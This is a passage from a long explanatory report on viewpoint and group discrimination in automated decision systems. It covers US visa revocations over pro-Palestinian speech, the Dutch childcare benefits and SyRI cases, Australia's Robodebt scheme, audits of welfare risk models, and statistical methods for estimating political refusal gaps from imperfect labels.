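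The file on Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University, contained her Canary Mission profile and an opinion article she had co-written that criticised the university's response to student resolutions on divestment. Homeland Security had not supplied "any evidence" of antisemitic activity or of public statements supporting terrorists, according to the memo recommending that Armstrong revoke her visa. Armstrong wrote "actions, not words" in the margin and approved the revocation.

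Mahmoud Khalil, a Columbia University graduate and permanent resident, had helped lead protests, and the analysts noted no criminal history in their report. Officials linked him to a protest where others had handed out Hamas leaflets, without evidence that he had handed out any himself. Armstrong warned Rubio that Homeland Security had found no other legal ground for deporting Khalil, and that courts might scrutinise the one they were using.

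US law lets the Secretary of State deport a foreigner whose presence could seriously harm foreign policy. The law forbids basing this on lawful "beliefs, statements, or associations" unless the Secretary personally decides that a compelling interest is at stake. When a court asked about earlier uses, the government could name only four, all in the 1990s, and none concerned speech inside the US.

Judge William Young ruled in September 2025 that the officials had deliberately targeted pro-Palestinian speech to silence others. He found the evidence for the policy clear and convincing. The evidence consisted of files that relied on speech, testimony from the people who made the decisions, and public statements such as Rubio's promise to revoke the visas of "Hamas supporters". The executive orders did not name a position on Gaza. Officials added that criterion, partly by adopting a private website's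 labels, much as a bank might adopt an entry in a commercial watchlist.

### What the software did, and which views it sought

According to the trial record, analysts rather than an algorithm chose the people it covers. Press reports suggested a more automated process. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students* summarises a March 2025 Axios report that the State Department would use AI to search student visa holders' accounts for signs of sympathy with Hamas. The department called the wider programme "Catch and Revoke".

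The car workers' union, UAW, and two other unions have brought a separate lawsuit over this surveillance. Their *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the government uses AI to monitor visa holders' posts for opinions it dislikes. The complaint cites reports on several suppliers, including Palantir, Babel Street, Fivecast and Penlink. In one purchasing document, Immigration and Customs Enforcement said that Penlink's tools could find patterns in a way that "would not be feasible through manual searches alone".

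These sources show what the agencies bought or could do, but not that a program's judgment of a post led to a particular revocation. Whether it did matters because, as with bank alerts, even a low error rate would affect many people. Software that wrongly flagged 1% of the roughly 55 million US visa holders would single out 550,000. Sarcasm, quotations and posts in other languages would probably raise the error rate.

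Since June 2025, consular officers have had to check the social media of all applicants for student and exchange visas, and in December 2025 the State Department extended the checks to skilled workers on H-1B visas and their families. Because the checks cover everyone in a visa category, they don't in themselves favor any opinion, and any discrimination by viewpoint would come from what officers count against an applicant.

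In October 2025 the State Department revoked the visas of six people over comments about the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. It published examples of their remarks, which made the reason for the revocations explicit. Celebrating a murder is ugly, but it is still expressing an opinion unless it amounts to a threat or incitement.

The UAW complaint also quotes instructions that reportedly accompanied new green card guidance in March 2026. Under these instructions, officers must treat a history of supporting "anti-American views" as "overwhelmingly negative". One example is a post that reads "Stop Israeli Terror in Palestine". If the quotations are accurate, the written rule now depends on viewpoint, since none of the quoted examples would count against someone who posted "Stop Palestinian terror in Israel". The complaint takes the quotations from *The New York Times*, so the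 full training materials would be better evidence.

### The argument from immigration powers

The government's main defence is that immigration is different. The law allows officials to revoke a visa at any time at their discretion, and courts have traditionally deferred to the president and Congress on who may enter or stay. In 1972 the Supreme Court let the government exclude Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom American professors had invited to speak, because officials had given a "facially legitimate and bona fide" reason. Armstrong also told Judge Young that mistakes in vetting could lead to another September 11.

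This argument has succeeded before. Two documentary film organisations challenged a rule that visa applicants must disclose their social media accounts, a policy from Trump's first term that the Biden administration defended. In *Doc Society v. Blinken* (2023), the US District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed the case because the claims ran "headlong into the discretion entrusted to Congress and to the President". An appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason: the organisations lacked standing (Bloomberg Law's *DC Circuit Nixes Suit Over Social Media Review for Visa Seekers* (2025)). But the rule required disclosure from almost every applicant, whatever their views, so the case is weak support for punishing one side of a debate.

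The government also argues that immigration law bars ordinary federal courts from hearing many of these complaints. A federal appeals court accepted a version of this argument in Khalil's case in January 2026, ruling that he had to go through the immigration courts first. The court did not decide whether the government had punished him for his opinions. The AAUP replies that the restriction does not apply to its case because it is challenging a general policy rather than anyone's deportation.

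### The rulings up to December 2026

In January 2026 Judge Young declared the deportation policy unconstitutional and set it aside, but he refused the injunction the professors had requested. Instead, he imposed what he called a sanction, meant to help the associations' members quickly challenge changes to their immigration status. The appeals court suspended the sanction. Both sides have finished their written arguments and are waiting for a hearing date, according to *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, a case page by the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute.

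In a second case, the State Department announced visa restrictions in May 2025 for foreigners involved in what it calls censorship, and told consular officers to check whether applicants had worked in content moderation. That December it extended the policy to permanent residents who had worked on disinformation, as described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump Cannot Use Immigration Law to Silence Technology Researchers*. Ars Technica's *Judge* (2026) notes that the written policy authorises investigations but does not require refusals.

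Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy on 14 July 2026, finding that it probably discriminates by viewpoint. The policy excludes people whose work officials consider censorship, and it would be unlikely to exclude a researcher who accused platforms of silencing conservatives. A ban on all content moderators, by contrast, would exclude a line of work, as a bank does when it refuses all gun dealers.

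In August, Judge Noël Wise in California went further than Young, holding that the provisions Rubio had used against foreigners for their speech are themselves unconstitutional. The free-speech group FIRE had brought the case with Stanford University's student newspaper (FIRE's *Federal court rules the statutes the Trump admin used*). Spitalniak (2026), in *Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*, quotes her as writing that freedom of speech "is not the government's to take". If higher courts agree, officials could not use the foreign policy exception against lawful speech at all, however fairly they applied it.

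The unions' lawsuit is the most likely to reveal how the software works. The government asked the court to dismiss it for lack of standing, but on 1 October 2026 Judge Alvin Hellerstein allowed it to continue, according to EFF (2026), which represents the unions. His decision does not confirm any of the unions' allegations. If the case reaches discovery, the unions' lawyers should request the search terms and instructions the agencies gave the software, its output, and, as with a bank's match log, a sample of the accounts that analysts reviewed and cleared.

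## What the Dutch and Australian welfare cases show

Outsiders learned how US officials chose foreign students only because a lawsuit forced officials to disclose their files. The record of two welfare scandals, one in the Netherlands and one in Australia, is much larger because official inquiries could demand documents and question the people involved. Neither scandal was about politics. They can be used to argue that a state able to ruin families through software could do the same to its political opponents, but that argument needs testing before anyone relies on it.

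### How the Dutch tax office turned small errors into large debts

The Dutch childcare benefit covers part of the cost of registered childcare for working parents. About 583,000 households received it, according to the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The tax office's benefits department paid parents in advance, based on their estimates of their income and childcare hours, and settled any difference after the end of the year. For poorer families the benefit covered nearly the whole bill, so the payments were large.

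From 2013 the department used software to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says this "risk classification model" scored applications by their risk of being inaccurate. The highest-scoring applications went to an official, who got no explanation of the score. One input was "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", and Amnesty concluded that this input raised the scores of applicants without Dutch citizenship (DutchNews.nl, *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling*, 2021).

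The official then asked the parent for contracts, invoices and proof of payment. A parent could lose the whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid bill. Suppose a year's childcare cost €12,000, with the benefit covering €11,000 and the parent owing €1,000. If the parent could prove paying only €800 of that share, a proportionate rule would have cut the benefit by about €183. The tax office instead demanded all €11,000 back. If officials thought the parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they also refused a normal repayment plan.

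Parents who appealed usually lost. The Council of State, the highest Dutch court for disputes with the government, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the data protection authority, called its rulings against the parents "of an unprecedented seriousness" (DutchNews.nl's *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021)).

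### What the regulator and parliament established

The data protection authority, which could inspect the tax office's systems, reported in July 2020 that the benefits department had misused nationality in several ways. The department should have deleted its records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities in 2014, but it still held them for over 1.4 million people in May 2018 (NL Times, *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality*, 2020). It had also used nationality in the risk model and in its search for organised fraud. "The whole system was set up and used in a discriminatory manner," Wolfsen said, according to the Associated Press (2020). The government accepted the authority's conclusions, and the authority fined the tax office €2.75 million in December 2021.

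A non-citizen's right to the benefit can depend on living in the country lawfully. The department could have checked that directly, without treating every non-citizen as a greater risk.

The regulator proved that the department used nationality, but not how many families suffered because of it. The risk model was only one route into an investigation. Officials also investigated all the customers of childcare agencies they suspected of fraud. In 2014, they stopped payments to more than 200 families who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven. Many of those parents had an immigrant background, but they came under suspicion through the agency rather than their own risk scores.

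The number of victims therefore doesn't measure how many mistakes the software made. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) refers to tens of thousands of people falsely accused, most from low-income families. By 2025 the government had recognised roughly 40,000 parents as victims, out of nearly 70,000 who had applied for compensation.

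A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020, in its report *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, the tax office, the administrative courts and parliament itself, which had demanded a tough line on fraud. The cabinet resigned a month later. A second, broader parliamentary inquiry, *Blind to People and the Law*, reached similar conclusions in 2024 and warned that such a scandal could happen again. The data protection authority found that same year that "very little has changed" in the government's use of algorithms (DutchNews.nl's *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024)).

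### The separate fraud list

The tax office also kept a list of suspected fraudsters, the Fraud Signalling Facility, which was separate from the risk model. The model scored each childcare benefit application, whereas the list held names entered by staff and also covered other taxes and benefits. It contained about 270,000 people when the tax office shut it down in 2020. People on it generally did not know they were listed, and could not get a mistaken entry removed. In April 2022 the data protection authority fined the finance ministry €3.7 million because the list broke privacy law in six ways (DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €3.7m for breaking privacy law with fraud suspect blacklist* (2022)).

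The consultancy PwC examined the list for the ministry and found that some staff had treated donations to mosques as a reason for suspicion. This is the closest thing in the Dutch record to selection by belief. Dutch taxpayers can deduct donations to parties and campaign groups as well as to mosques, so the tax office can usually see those donations in tax returns too. However, PwC's finding concerns religion and does not show that anyone looked for political donations.

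### Why a court stopped SyRI

SyRI, short for System Risk Indication, was a third Dutch system, run by the ministry of social affairs. A city or agency could ask the ministry to combine government records on the residents of a chosen area, including data on work, benefits, taxes, debts and housing. An intermediary replaced the names with codes, ran the data through a risk model and restored the names of the people it flagged. After analysts reviewed these cases, the ministry could send the agencies "risk reports". The known projects concentrated on poor neighbourhoods.

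In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The government had refused to disclose the model or its indicators, arguing that fraudsters would adapt. The judges accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but ruled against the government because neither they nor the residents could verify how the system worked. They saw a risk that it would discriminate against poor people and immigrants, though they could not determine whether it did. The government did not appeal.

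### How Robodebt invented income

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran from July 2015 to November 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. It used a simple calculation rather than machine learning. Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, a Federal Court judgment, describes the method:

1. The software took the income that the tax office had on record for a person and spread it evenly over the period it covered, often a full year.
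2. It compared the resulting fortnightly figure with what the person had reported while on benefits.
3. If the two differed, the person had to explain why.
4. If the explanation did not satisfy the department, or never came, the person owed a debt, which the government could take from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

A person might earn A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of work, then lose the job and spend the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits, truthfully reporting no income.

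| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings the software assumed | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The annual total is correct, but the software has assigned half of it to the months without work. Suppose the benefit is A$600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100. Assumed earnings of A$1,000 would reduce it by A$450, so over 13 fortnights the person appears to have been overpaid A$5,850 when the true overpayment is zero.

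Someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and hid it while claiming benefits would have the same annual total as the honest claimant. No adjustment to the software could have distinguished the two from tax data alone. Only payslips or bank statements for the individual fortnights could show who had hidden income.

Income averaging is accurate for people whose pay never changes, but few of them need benefits. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, analysed the department's data for the official inquiry. In *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, published in The Conversation, he points out that averaging works particularly badly for students because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

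Officials had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances and often with the recipient's agreement. Under Robodebt it became the default, and the government removed staff from most of the process to achieve the savings it had promised. According to passages of the inquiry's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces, recipients had to disprove the calculation or face a debt and, under the original plan, an automatic 10% penalty. In the example, the penalty would add A$585. The checks went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people had to find payslips from employers that might no longer exist, although the department had the power to ask employers itself.

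### The Royal Commission and the final bill

Australia's Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses, according to its *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. Its head, Catherine Holmes, concluded in July 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal". She found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister who took the plan to cabinet and later became prime minister, had failed to make sure it was lawful and that his colleagues knew what it involved.

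Holmes also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026. It cleared four and found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell intentionally misled another department in 2015 while officials were preparing the proposal for cabinet. Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman, the government's complaints watchdog, during his 2017 investigation of the scheme. The commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors because too little of the evidence would be admissible in a criminal trial, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*.

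Robodebt continued even though recipients kept winning at a tribunal. Beach notes that the tribunal had rejected income averaging in many decisions and that the government had legal advice that it was unlawful. The government did not appeal against the rulings, which were mostly unpublished and did not bind it in other cases. A recipient who won could therefore get one debt cancelled while the software kept making the same error for everyone else.

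The government has since admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts based only on averaging. It had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered some A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It refunded or cancelled these debts and paid about A$112 million in compensation under a first settlement. In June 2026 Beach approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, an average of roughly A$3,500 each after the litigation funder's commission. Services Australia expects fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while claimants who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least mid-2028 (*New robodebt class action settlement*). SBS News puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion (*Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026).

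The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) explains that these figures exclude a separate group of unlawful debts worth A$4.31 billion, which affected almost three million people.

### Did officials select anyone for their politics?

None of these inquiries reported that officials had selected people for their political views. This is only limited evidence that it didn't happen, because none of the inquiries set out to look for it. The Dutch regulator investigated the use of nationality, and the Royal Commission mainly examined who had approved an unlawful scheme and why it lasted so long.

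The way Robodebt worked is better evidence. The software compared two records of income, neither of which contained anything about politics, so the calculation could not identify critics. An official could still have used the results selectively, for instance by pursuing a critic's debt harder than other people's.

The Australian government did retaliate against critics by other means. In February 2017 the writer Andie Fox published an article criticising the debt recovery programme. The office of Alan Tudge, the human services minister, then gave details of her relationship, tax and claims history to a journalist, who published a rebuttal (Digital Rights Watch's *Centrelink duty of care has failed, regardless of Information Commissioner finding* (2018)). The office sent some of these details by mistake, according to a *Guardian* report reprinted by the blog North Coast Voices.

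The department discussed other cases besides Fox's. Crikey reports that it told a Senate committee it had considered disclosing customers' information to journalists seven times between September 2016 and March 2017. Tudge's former media adviser, Rachelle Miller, later testified that his office had asked for the files of people who complained in the press and had passed details to journalists (SBS News' *Shut this story down*).

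Australia's privacy regulator found no breach in Fox's case in 2018. The Royal Commission was much harsher about Tudge's general practice of using recipients' information to discourage criticism, which it said "represented an abuse of that power". Shorten, then the minister responsible, quotes the passage in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, since a minister can abuse power by making a disclosure that privacy law permits.

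This was retaliation for a political opinion, but it was not scoring. Officials said Fox's debt concerned a family benefit from 2011–12 and was not a Robodebt. The minister noticed her because she had written an article, and he disclosed her file rather than changing her entitlements. Evidence of political scoring might show, for example, that recipients who publicly criticised the scheme received more debt notices over the following year than similar recipients who did not.

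### Which lessons apply to politics

The Dutch department had a plausible reason to record citizenship, but it then used the yes-or-no field as a sign of risk. Records of donations, memberships or employers could become proxies for political views in the same way.

If officials had put party membership into either system, secrecy would also have made it at least as hard for the people affected to discover as nationality was. Dutch parents who asked for their files in 2019 received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out, and the judges in the SyRI case never saw the model. European data protection law now gives people affected by such systems somewhat stronger rights to an explanation.

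More worrying still, both systems ran for years even though both countries had courts or tribunals, an ombudsman and an active press. In the Netherlands the highest court backed the tax office, while in Australia the tribunals ruled correctly but the government carried on. An auditor should therefore check what happened after people won their appeals, since an appeal form proves little. Wilson's conduct also shows that a watchdog who relies on an agency's own description can be misled.

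These cases are much weaker evidence that officials would have a motive to discriminate politically. Dutch and Australian ministers wanted to catch fraud and save money, and being tough on benefit recipients was popular. Officials who are careless about poor people's rights may have no wish to harm the opposition's voters, who include many people the government hopes to win over. The scandals do show that a large unlawful system can survive for years in a democracy, so the absence of a known political scandal at another agency is only weak evidence that the agency doesn't discriminate by viewpoint. This doesn't justify assuming that it does.

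Political discrimination would also be harder to prove. The Dutch tax office recorded nationality in its database, so the regulator could establish that the office had used it by reading the list of inputs. Few welfare agencies record how people vote, so a political effect would more likely come from unintended proxies, which are harder to spot.

Robodebt also shows how a simple tally could mislead. Its errors mostly affected students and people with irregular work, who tend to be young, and younger Australians vote more for Labor and the Greens than older ones do. A researcher who matched the debts to voting data would probably have found that left-leaning voters received more than their share. Because the scheme belonged to a conservative government, this would have looked like persecution, although the averaging formula would have produced the same result without any political motive.

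### What auditors found inside four welfare models

Auditors can avoid some of this guesswork if they can examine the model itself. How much they learn depends on whether they get the code, the data behind it, or the outcomes of real cases.

In France, the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net used freedom of information law to obtain the source code of two older versions of a model from the national family benefits agency, CNAF. It published its analysis in 2023. The agency scores households every month to decide which claims to check, and these households include about 32 million people, counting children. The code used about 40 inputs. Having a low income, being unemployed, living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood and working while receiving a disability benefit all raised the score.

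The agency replied that the software looks for payment errors, not dishonesty, and that errors are more common in complicated claims. That may well be true, since a disabled person whose pay varies has more to declare and so more to get wrong. But it means people with the most complicated lives also face the most checks. The code shows which characteristics raise a score, but without the agency's records, outsiders could not calculate how often each group was wrongly suspected. Fifteen organisations, including La Quadrature and Amnesty, challenged the system before France's highest administrative court in October 2024.

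In Denmark, Amnesty examined a model that looked for people who had moved abroad without telling the welfare authority. It found that 90% of the cases opened because of the model were not fraud (Fortune, 2024). How well the model performed depends on how common this kind of fraud was. If only 1% of all recipients had committed it, the model would have found fraud ten times as often as picking people at random. Amnesty also objected that the model used citizenship as an input, and that objection does not depend on the model's accuracy.

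Rotterdam used a model between 2017 and 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients each year for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and its training data, which the city had included by accident. The group and the magazine *WIRED* published their findings in 2023. The model had 315 inputs, including caseworkers' impressions of people, and was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations.

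The journalists ran invented recipients through the model, changing one characteristic at a time. Being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch raised the score. Nationality was not an input, but language skills partly acted as a proxy for it. The experiment shows how these characteristics affected the score, but not that the people with high scores were innocent. The training data could not show this either, because officials had chosen many of the earlier cases themselves, and nobody knew what they would have found among the people they did not investigate. Rotterdam had suspended the model in 2021, after the city's audit office criticised it.

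Amsterdam tried to build a fair system from the start and let Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* study the results, which they published in 2025. Its Smart Check model used only 15 characteristics to select new welfare applications for investigation, and these did not include nationality, gender or age. The city trained the model on about 3,400 earlier investigations. It then compared how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups, and found that the first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often, even though it did not use nationality as an input.

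Engineers then gave some past cases more weight and others less, until the gap in the test data had nearly disappeared. In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on almost 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation, and the city abandoned the project.

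Testing on old data had therefore not been enough, and Amsterdam found this out only because it followed live cases to their outcome. It could also calculate the error rate for each group because it had every applicant's nationality and gender on file. An auditor who wanted to do the same for supporters of different political parties would first have to find out which party each applicant supported.

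## Finding out applicants' politics and measuring the gap

Few companies know how their customers vote, and they have good reason not to collect that information, because someone could leak or misuse it. An auditor therefore has to get data on applicants' politics from another source, and every source has gaps or errors.

Suppose a payment company has 10,000 applicants, half of whom support party A and half party B. Its software refuses 200 of the 5,000 A supporters (4%) and 350 of the 5,000 B supporters (7%). The company does not know this, because it has never asked applicants about their politics. An auditor who had these figures could rule out chance, because if both groups faced the same risk of refusal, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one in a billion audits. The figures alone would not explain the gap, which could come from hostility to party B or from some other difference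 between the groups.

### Why the four-fifths test misses the gap

This company would pass the best-known American test, the four-fifths rule. The EEOC (2024), which enforces US law on discrimination at work, sets out the rule in hiring guidelines that date from 1978. Federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the most successful group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact".

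The payment company approves 96% of A supporters and 93% of B supporters. Dividing 93 by 96 gives 0.97, far above the 0.8 threshold, although the company refuses B supporters 1.75 times as often (7% against 4%). It could refuse 23% of B supporters, nearly six times the rate for A supporters, and still meet the threshold.

The rule works better when few people succeed. An employer that hired 10% of one group and 7% of another would fail it because the ratio is 0.7, even though the gap is again three points. When a company approves nearly everyone, an auditor should compare refusal rates and report the gap in points as well as the ratio.

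The guidelines can still count smaller differences if they are both statistically and practically significant. The three-point gap easily meets the first condition, and the 150 extra refusals arguably meet the second. But the guidelines cover race, sex and ethnic group in employment, so they would not apply to a payment company's treatment of political views. They may not continue to apply to employers either. EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed adverse impact in AI hiring tools, but in June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of the law. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, with final action projected for November 2026. An auditor can still use the guidelines' arithmetic for any trait.

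### Asking the applicants

Applicants know their own politics better than anyone could infer from a database, and a voluntary survey has their consent. It can also record opinions that party labels don't capture, such as opposition to vaccine mandates, but few people answer.

A 2021 Florida law required public universities to survey students and staff every year about whether they felt free to express their views. The Florida Board of Governors' *Intellectual Freedom and Viewpoint Diversity 2022 Survey* (2022) records 8,835 responses from 368,120 students, or 2.4%. The rate ranged from 0.6% at one university to 12.1% at two others. Inside Higher Ed reports that the staff union had urged people to ignore the survey. Phalin's *Florida's Viewpoint Diversity and Intellectual Freedom Survey* (2022) notes that researchers who worked on it had worried about its use and design. The second round reached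 almost 15% of students, according to RealClearEducation's *Who's Afraid of Viewpoint Diversity in Florida?* (2024).

Florida's survey was anonymous. An audit has to connect each answer to a decision, so it can't offer as much privacy and may well get fewer answers.

At Florida's first response rate, the payment company would hear from about 120 supporters of each party, including perhaps five refused A supporters and eight refused B supporters, which is too few to support any conclusion. A larger survey could be more misleading if some groups were likelier to answer than others. Suppose 20% of refused B supporters reply because they are angry, but only 10% of all other applicants do. The auditor would then find a refusal rate of 4% for party A and 13% for party B, a gap three times the true one.

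Asking about politics on the application form would get more answers, but applicants would reasonably suspect that their answers affected the decision, and the company would hold data it is better off without. A separate body should survey applicants after the decision, and should try as hard to reach people the company approved as people it rejected.

### Voter files and donation records

In the US, an auditor can look applicants up in state lists of registered voters, which may show the party they chose where voters can register by party. Pew Research Center (2018) studied the commercial versions of these files in detail. Applicants registered before the audit existed, so it cannot have influenced their choice. However, the record can be out of date, and some people register with a party mainly to vote in its primary. The lists also omit anyone who isn't registered, including foreign citizens.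 Britain's electoral register does not record party.

Applicants' records also have to be matched to the voter file. When Pew Research Center gave five vendors the same survey panel, they found between 50% and 79% of its members. The vendor that found the fewest was the most accurate, with reviewers judging 99% of its matches likely to be accurate, compared with 94% to 97% for the others. An auditor therefore has to choose between leaving more applicants unmatched and matching more applicants to the wrong person's party.

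Where the state does not record party, vendors predict it. Capitol Weekly describes predictions based on the precinct's past votes, the neighbourhood's income and education, and voters' surnames. TargetSmart's *Understanding modeled data* explains that the company marks its own predictions as "Modeled" so that clients don't mistake them for registrations. Pew found that vendors' predictions were correct for a majority of people, but an auditor needs the exact figure, because with two parties a coin toss would be right half the time.

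A donation is stronger evidence of someone's politics than a prediction, and US federal law makes public the names of people who give a campaign more than $200. Most people never give that much, and those who do are richer and more committed than the average supporter. Some business owners also give to both sides. The payment company may have records of smaller donations among its own transactions, but searching them for political clues would mean building the kind of profile the audit is supposed to guard against.

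Voter registration and donation records are public, but voters and donors never agreed to let a payment company's auditor use them. An applicant who doesn't mind a researcher counting registrations might still object strongly to a file that links her party to her refused application.

### How wrong labels shrink the gap

Suppose the auditor buys predictions that are right for 80% of each party's supporters. Of the 5,000 applicants labeled as supporters of Party A, 4,000 support Party A and 1,000 support Party B.

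| Label | A supporters | B supporters | Refusals | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 1,000 | 160 + 70 = 230 | 4.6% |
| B | 1,000 | 4,000 | 40 + 280 = 320 | 6.4% |

The gap has shrunk from 3 points to 1.8, because each labelled group now contains some of the other party's supporters. If *q* is the share of labels that are right:

measured gap = (2*q* − 1) × true gap

With *q* at 0.8, the multiplier is 0.6. Dividing the measured 1.8 points by 0.6 recovers the true 3 points. At 55% accuracy, the multiplier would be 0.1, so the labels would be almost useless.

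The correction depends on several assumptions:

- **The parties have equal numbers of applicants.** If 8,000 applicants supported A and 2,000 supported B, half of the B labels would be wrong, and dividing by 0.6 would give 2.2 points instead of 3. The general divisor is the share of A labels that are right, plus the share of B labels that are right, minus 1.
- **The labels are equally accurate for both parties.** If they are not, the general divisor applies here too.
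- **Mistakes have nothing to do with refusals.** Within each party, the company must refuse wrongly labelled people as often as correctly labelled ones.
- **The 80% is true of these applicants.** A vendor may have measured it on regular voters, who are easier to classify than people who never vote.

Correcting the gap also increases the uncertainty. With perfect labels, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2.1 to 3.9 points. After the correction, it runs from about 1.5 to 4.5 points, even if the auditor knows exactly how accurate the labels are.

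To measure the labels' accuracy, the auditor can ask a random sample of applicants about their politics and compare the answers with the labels. If 400 people answered honestly and 80% of the labels were right, the true accuracy would probably lie between 76% and 84%. The corrected gap would then be between 2.6 and 3.5 points, before allowing for chance variation in the refusals. The auditor should also check the labels' accuracy separately for refused applicants, since the third assumption fails if the labels are less accurate for them.

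### When mistakes follow the neighbourhood

Area vote shares are the least intrusive way to estimate applicants' politics, because election results are public and the company already has each applicant's address. But in a district that voted 60% for party B, labelling everyone a B supporter is wrong for four people in ten.

Area labels can also make a gap look larger than it is. Suppose the 10,000 applicants came from two districts of 5,000, a poor one where 60% support B and a rich one where 60% support A. The software does not use applicants' politics, but it refuses 7% of applicants from the poor district and 4% from the rich one. The true refusal rates are then 5.8% for B supporters and 5.2% for A supporters, a gap of 0.6 points. An auditor who labels each district by its majority party will report rates of 7% and 4%, a gap of 3 points, which is five times the true gap. Dividing by a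 correction factor would inflate the reported gap further.

Similarly, *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) predicted race from location alone in public mortgage data and found that assigning each person to a racial group this way overstated the gap. The error also varied with the threshold, the minimum predicted probability required to assign someone to a group.

An auditor can statistically estimate each applicant's probability of supporting B from their address, age, name and other details. The auditor can then count someone with a 60% probability as 0.6 of a B supporter and 0.4 of an A supporter, instead of assigning them to one party. In the two-district example, this gives the exact figures, 5.8% and 5.2%, because refusals there depended only on the district.

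The weighted estimate fails when the software reacts to politics itself, so it is least reliable when there is discrimination to find. In the original company example, if a model gives half the applicants an 80% chance of supporting B and the other half a 20% chance, and those probabilities are accurate, the weighted estimate of the gap is only 1.1 points, less than the 1.8 from simple labels. *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024) proves that the weighted estimate is biased whenever decisions still depend on the group after allowing for the details in the model.

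*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus and Mao, 2019) shows that an auditor cannot determine many common measures of unequal treatment from such predictions, however much data they have. For the payment company, even with accurate probabilities and a full list of refusals, an auditor could not rule out that all 550 refused applicants support B, or that none do. The gap could be anywhere from 11 points against B to 11 points against A. An auditor can narrow that range only by making assumptions or by learning the real politics of some refused applicants.

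### When only activists have labels

If the auditor relies on donations, candidacies and public posts, the labels may be nearly all correct but cover only activists. For example, the software might refuse 100 of 500 party B activists (20%) and 25 of 500 party A activists (5%). The auditor would then measure a gap of 15 points, although the gap is 1.7 points among everyone else and still 3 points overall.

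Conversely, activists might run registered organisations with tidy accounts and qualify easily, while a postcode rule excluded ordinary B supporters whom the auditor couldn't identify.

Dividing by 0.6 does not help here, because the labels are correct but the people who have them differ from the people who don't. The auditor should report the result as a finding about activists. That finding may be useful, since activists are the customers most likely to complain of political exclusion, but it is weak evidence of how the company treats a party's voters.

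### What Northern Ireland counts instead

Northern Ireland forbids political discrimination at work but does not require employers to record anyone's political opinions. Since 1990 it has monitored whether workers belong to the Protestant or the Catholic community. Protestants have mostly voted for parties that want to stay in the UK, and Catholics for parties that favour a united Ireland, so a worker's community can serve as a rough substitute for their political views.

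The sample form in the Equality Commission for Northern Ireland's *Monitoring for the purposes of Section 75* (2022) offers three answers: Protestant, Catholic or neither. It carries a reference number instead of a name, and only the employer's monitoring officer can match the number to the applicant. Applicants may leave the form blank, but the employer can then work out their community from other written information. *The Fair Employment and Treatment (Northern Ireland) Order 1998* mentions schools as a possible clue, and allows regulations that make it an offence to disclose someone's recorded community. Employers send totals to the commission every year and must review at least every three years whether both communities have "fair participation".

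This produces far better coverage than any voluntary survey of opinions. The Equality Commission for Northern Ireland's *Fair Employment Monitoring Report No.34* covers 598,854 workers in 2023, about two thirds of everyone in employment, and records a community for 84% of them. Among people with a recorded community, Catholics made up 53.2% of applicants and 52.9% of those appointed. The two communities' success rates therefore differed by about 1%, though opposite biases at different employers could cancel out in a national total.

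The Catholic share of the monitored workforce rose from 40.3% in 2001 to 50.5% in 2023, but it is hard to tell how much equality law contributed. A research paper for the Northern Ireland Assembly on the earlier decades listed demography, education and the decline of manufacturing as causes alongside equality law.

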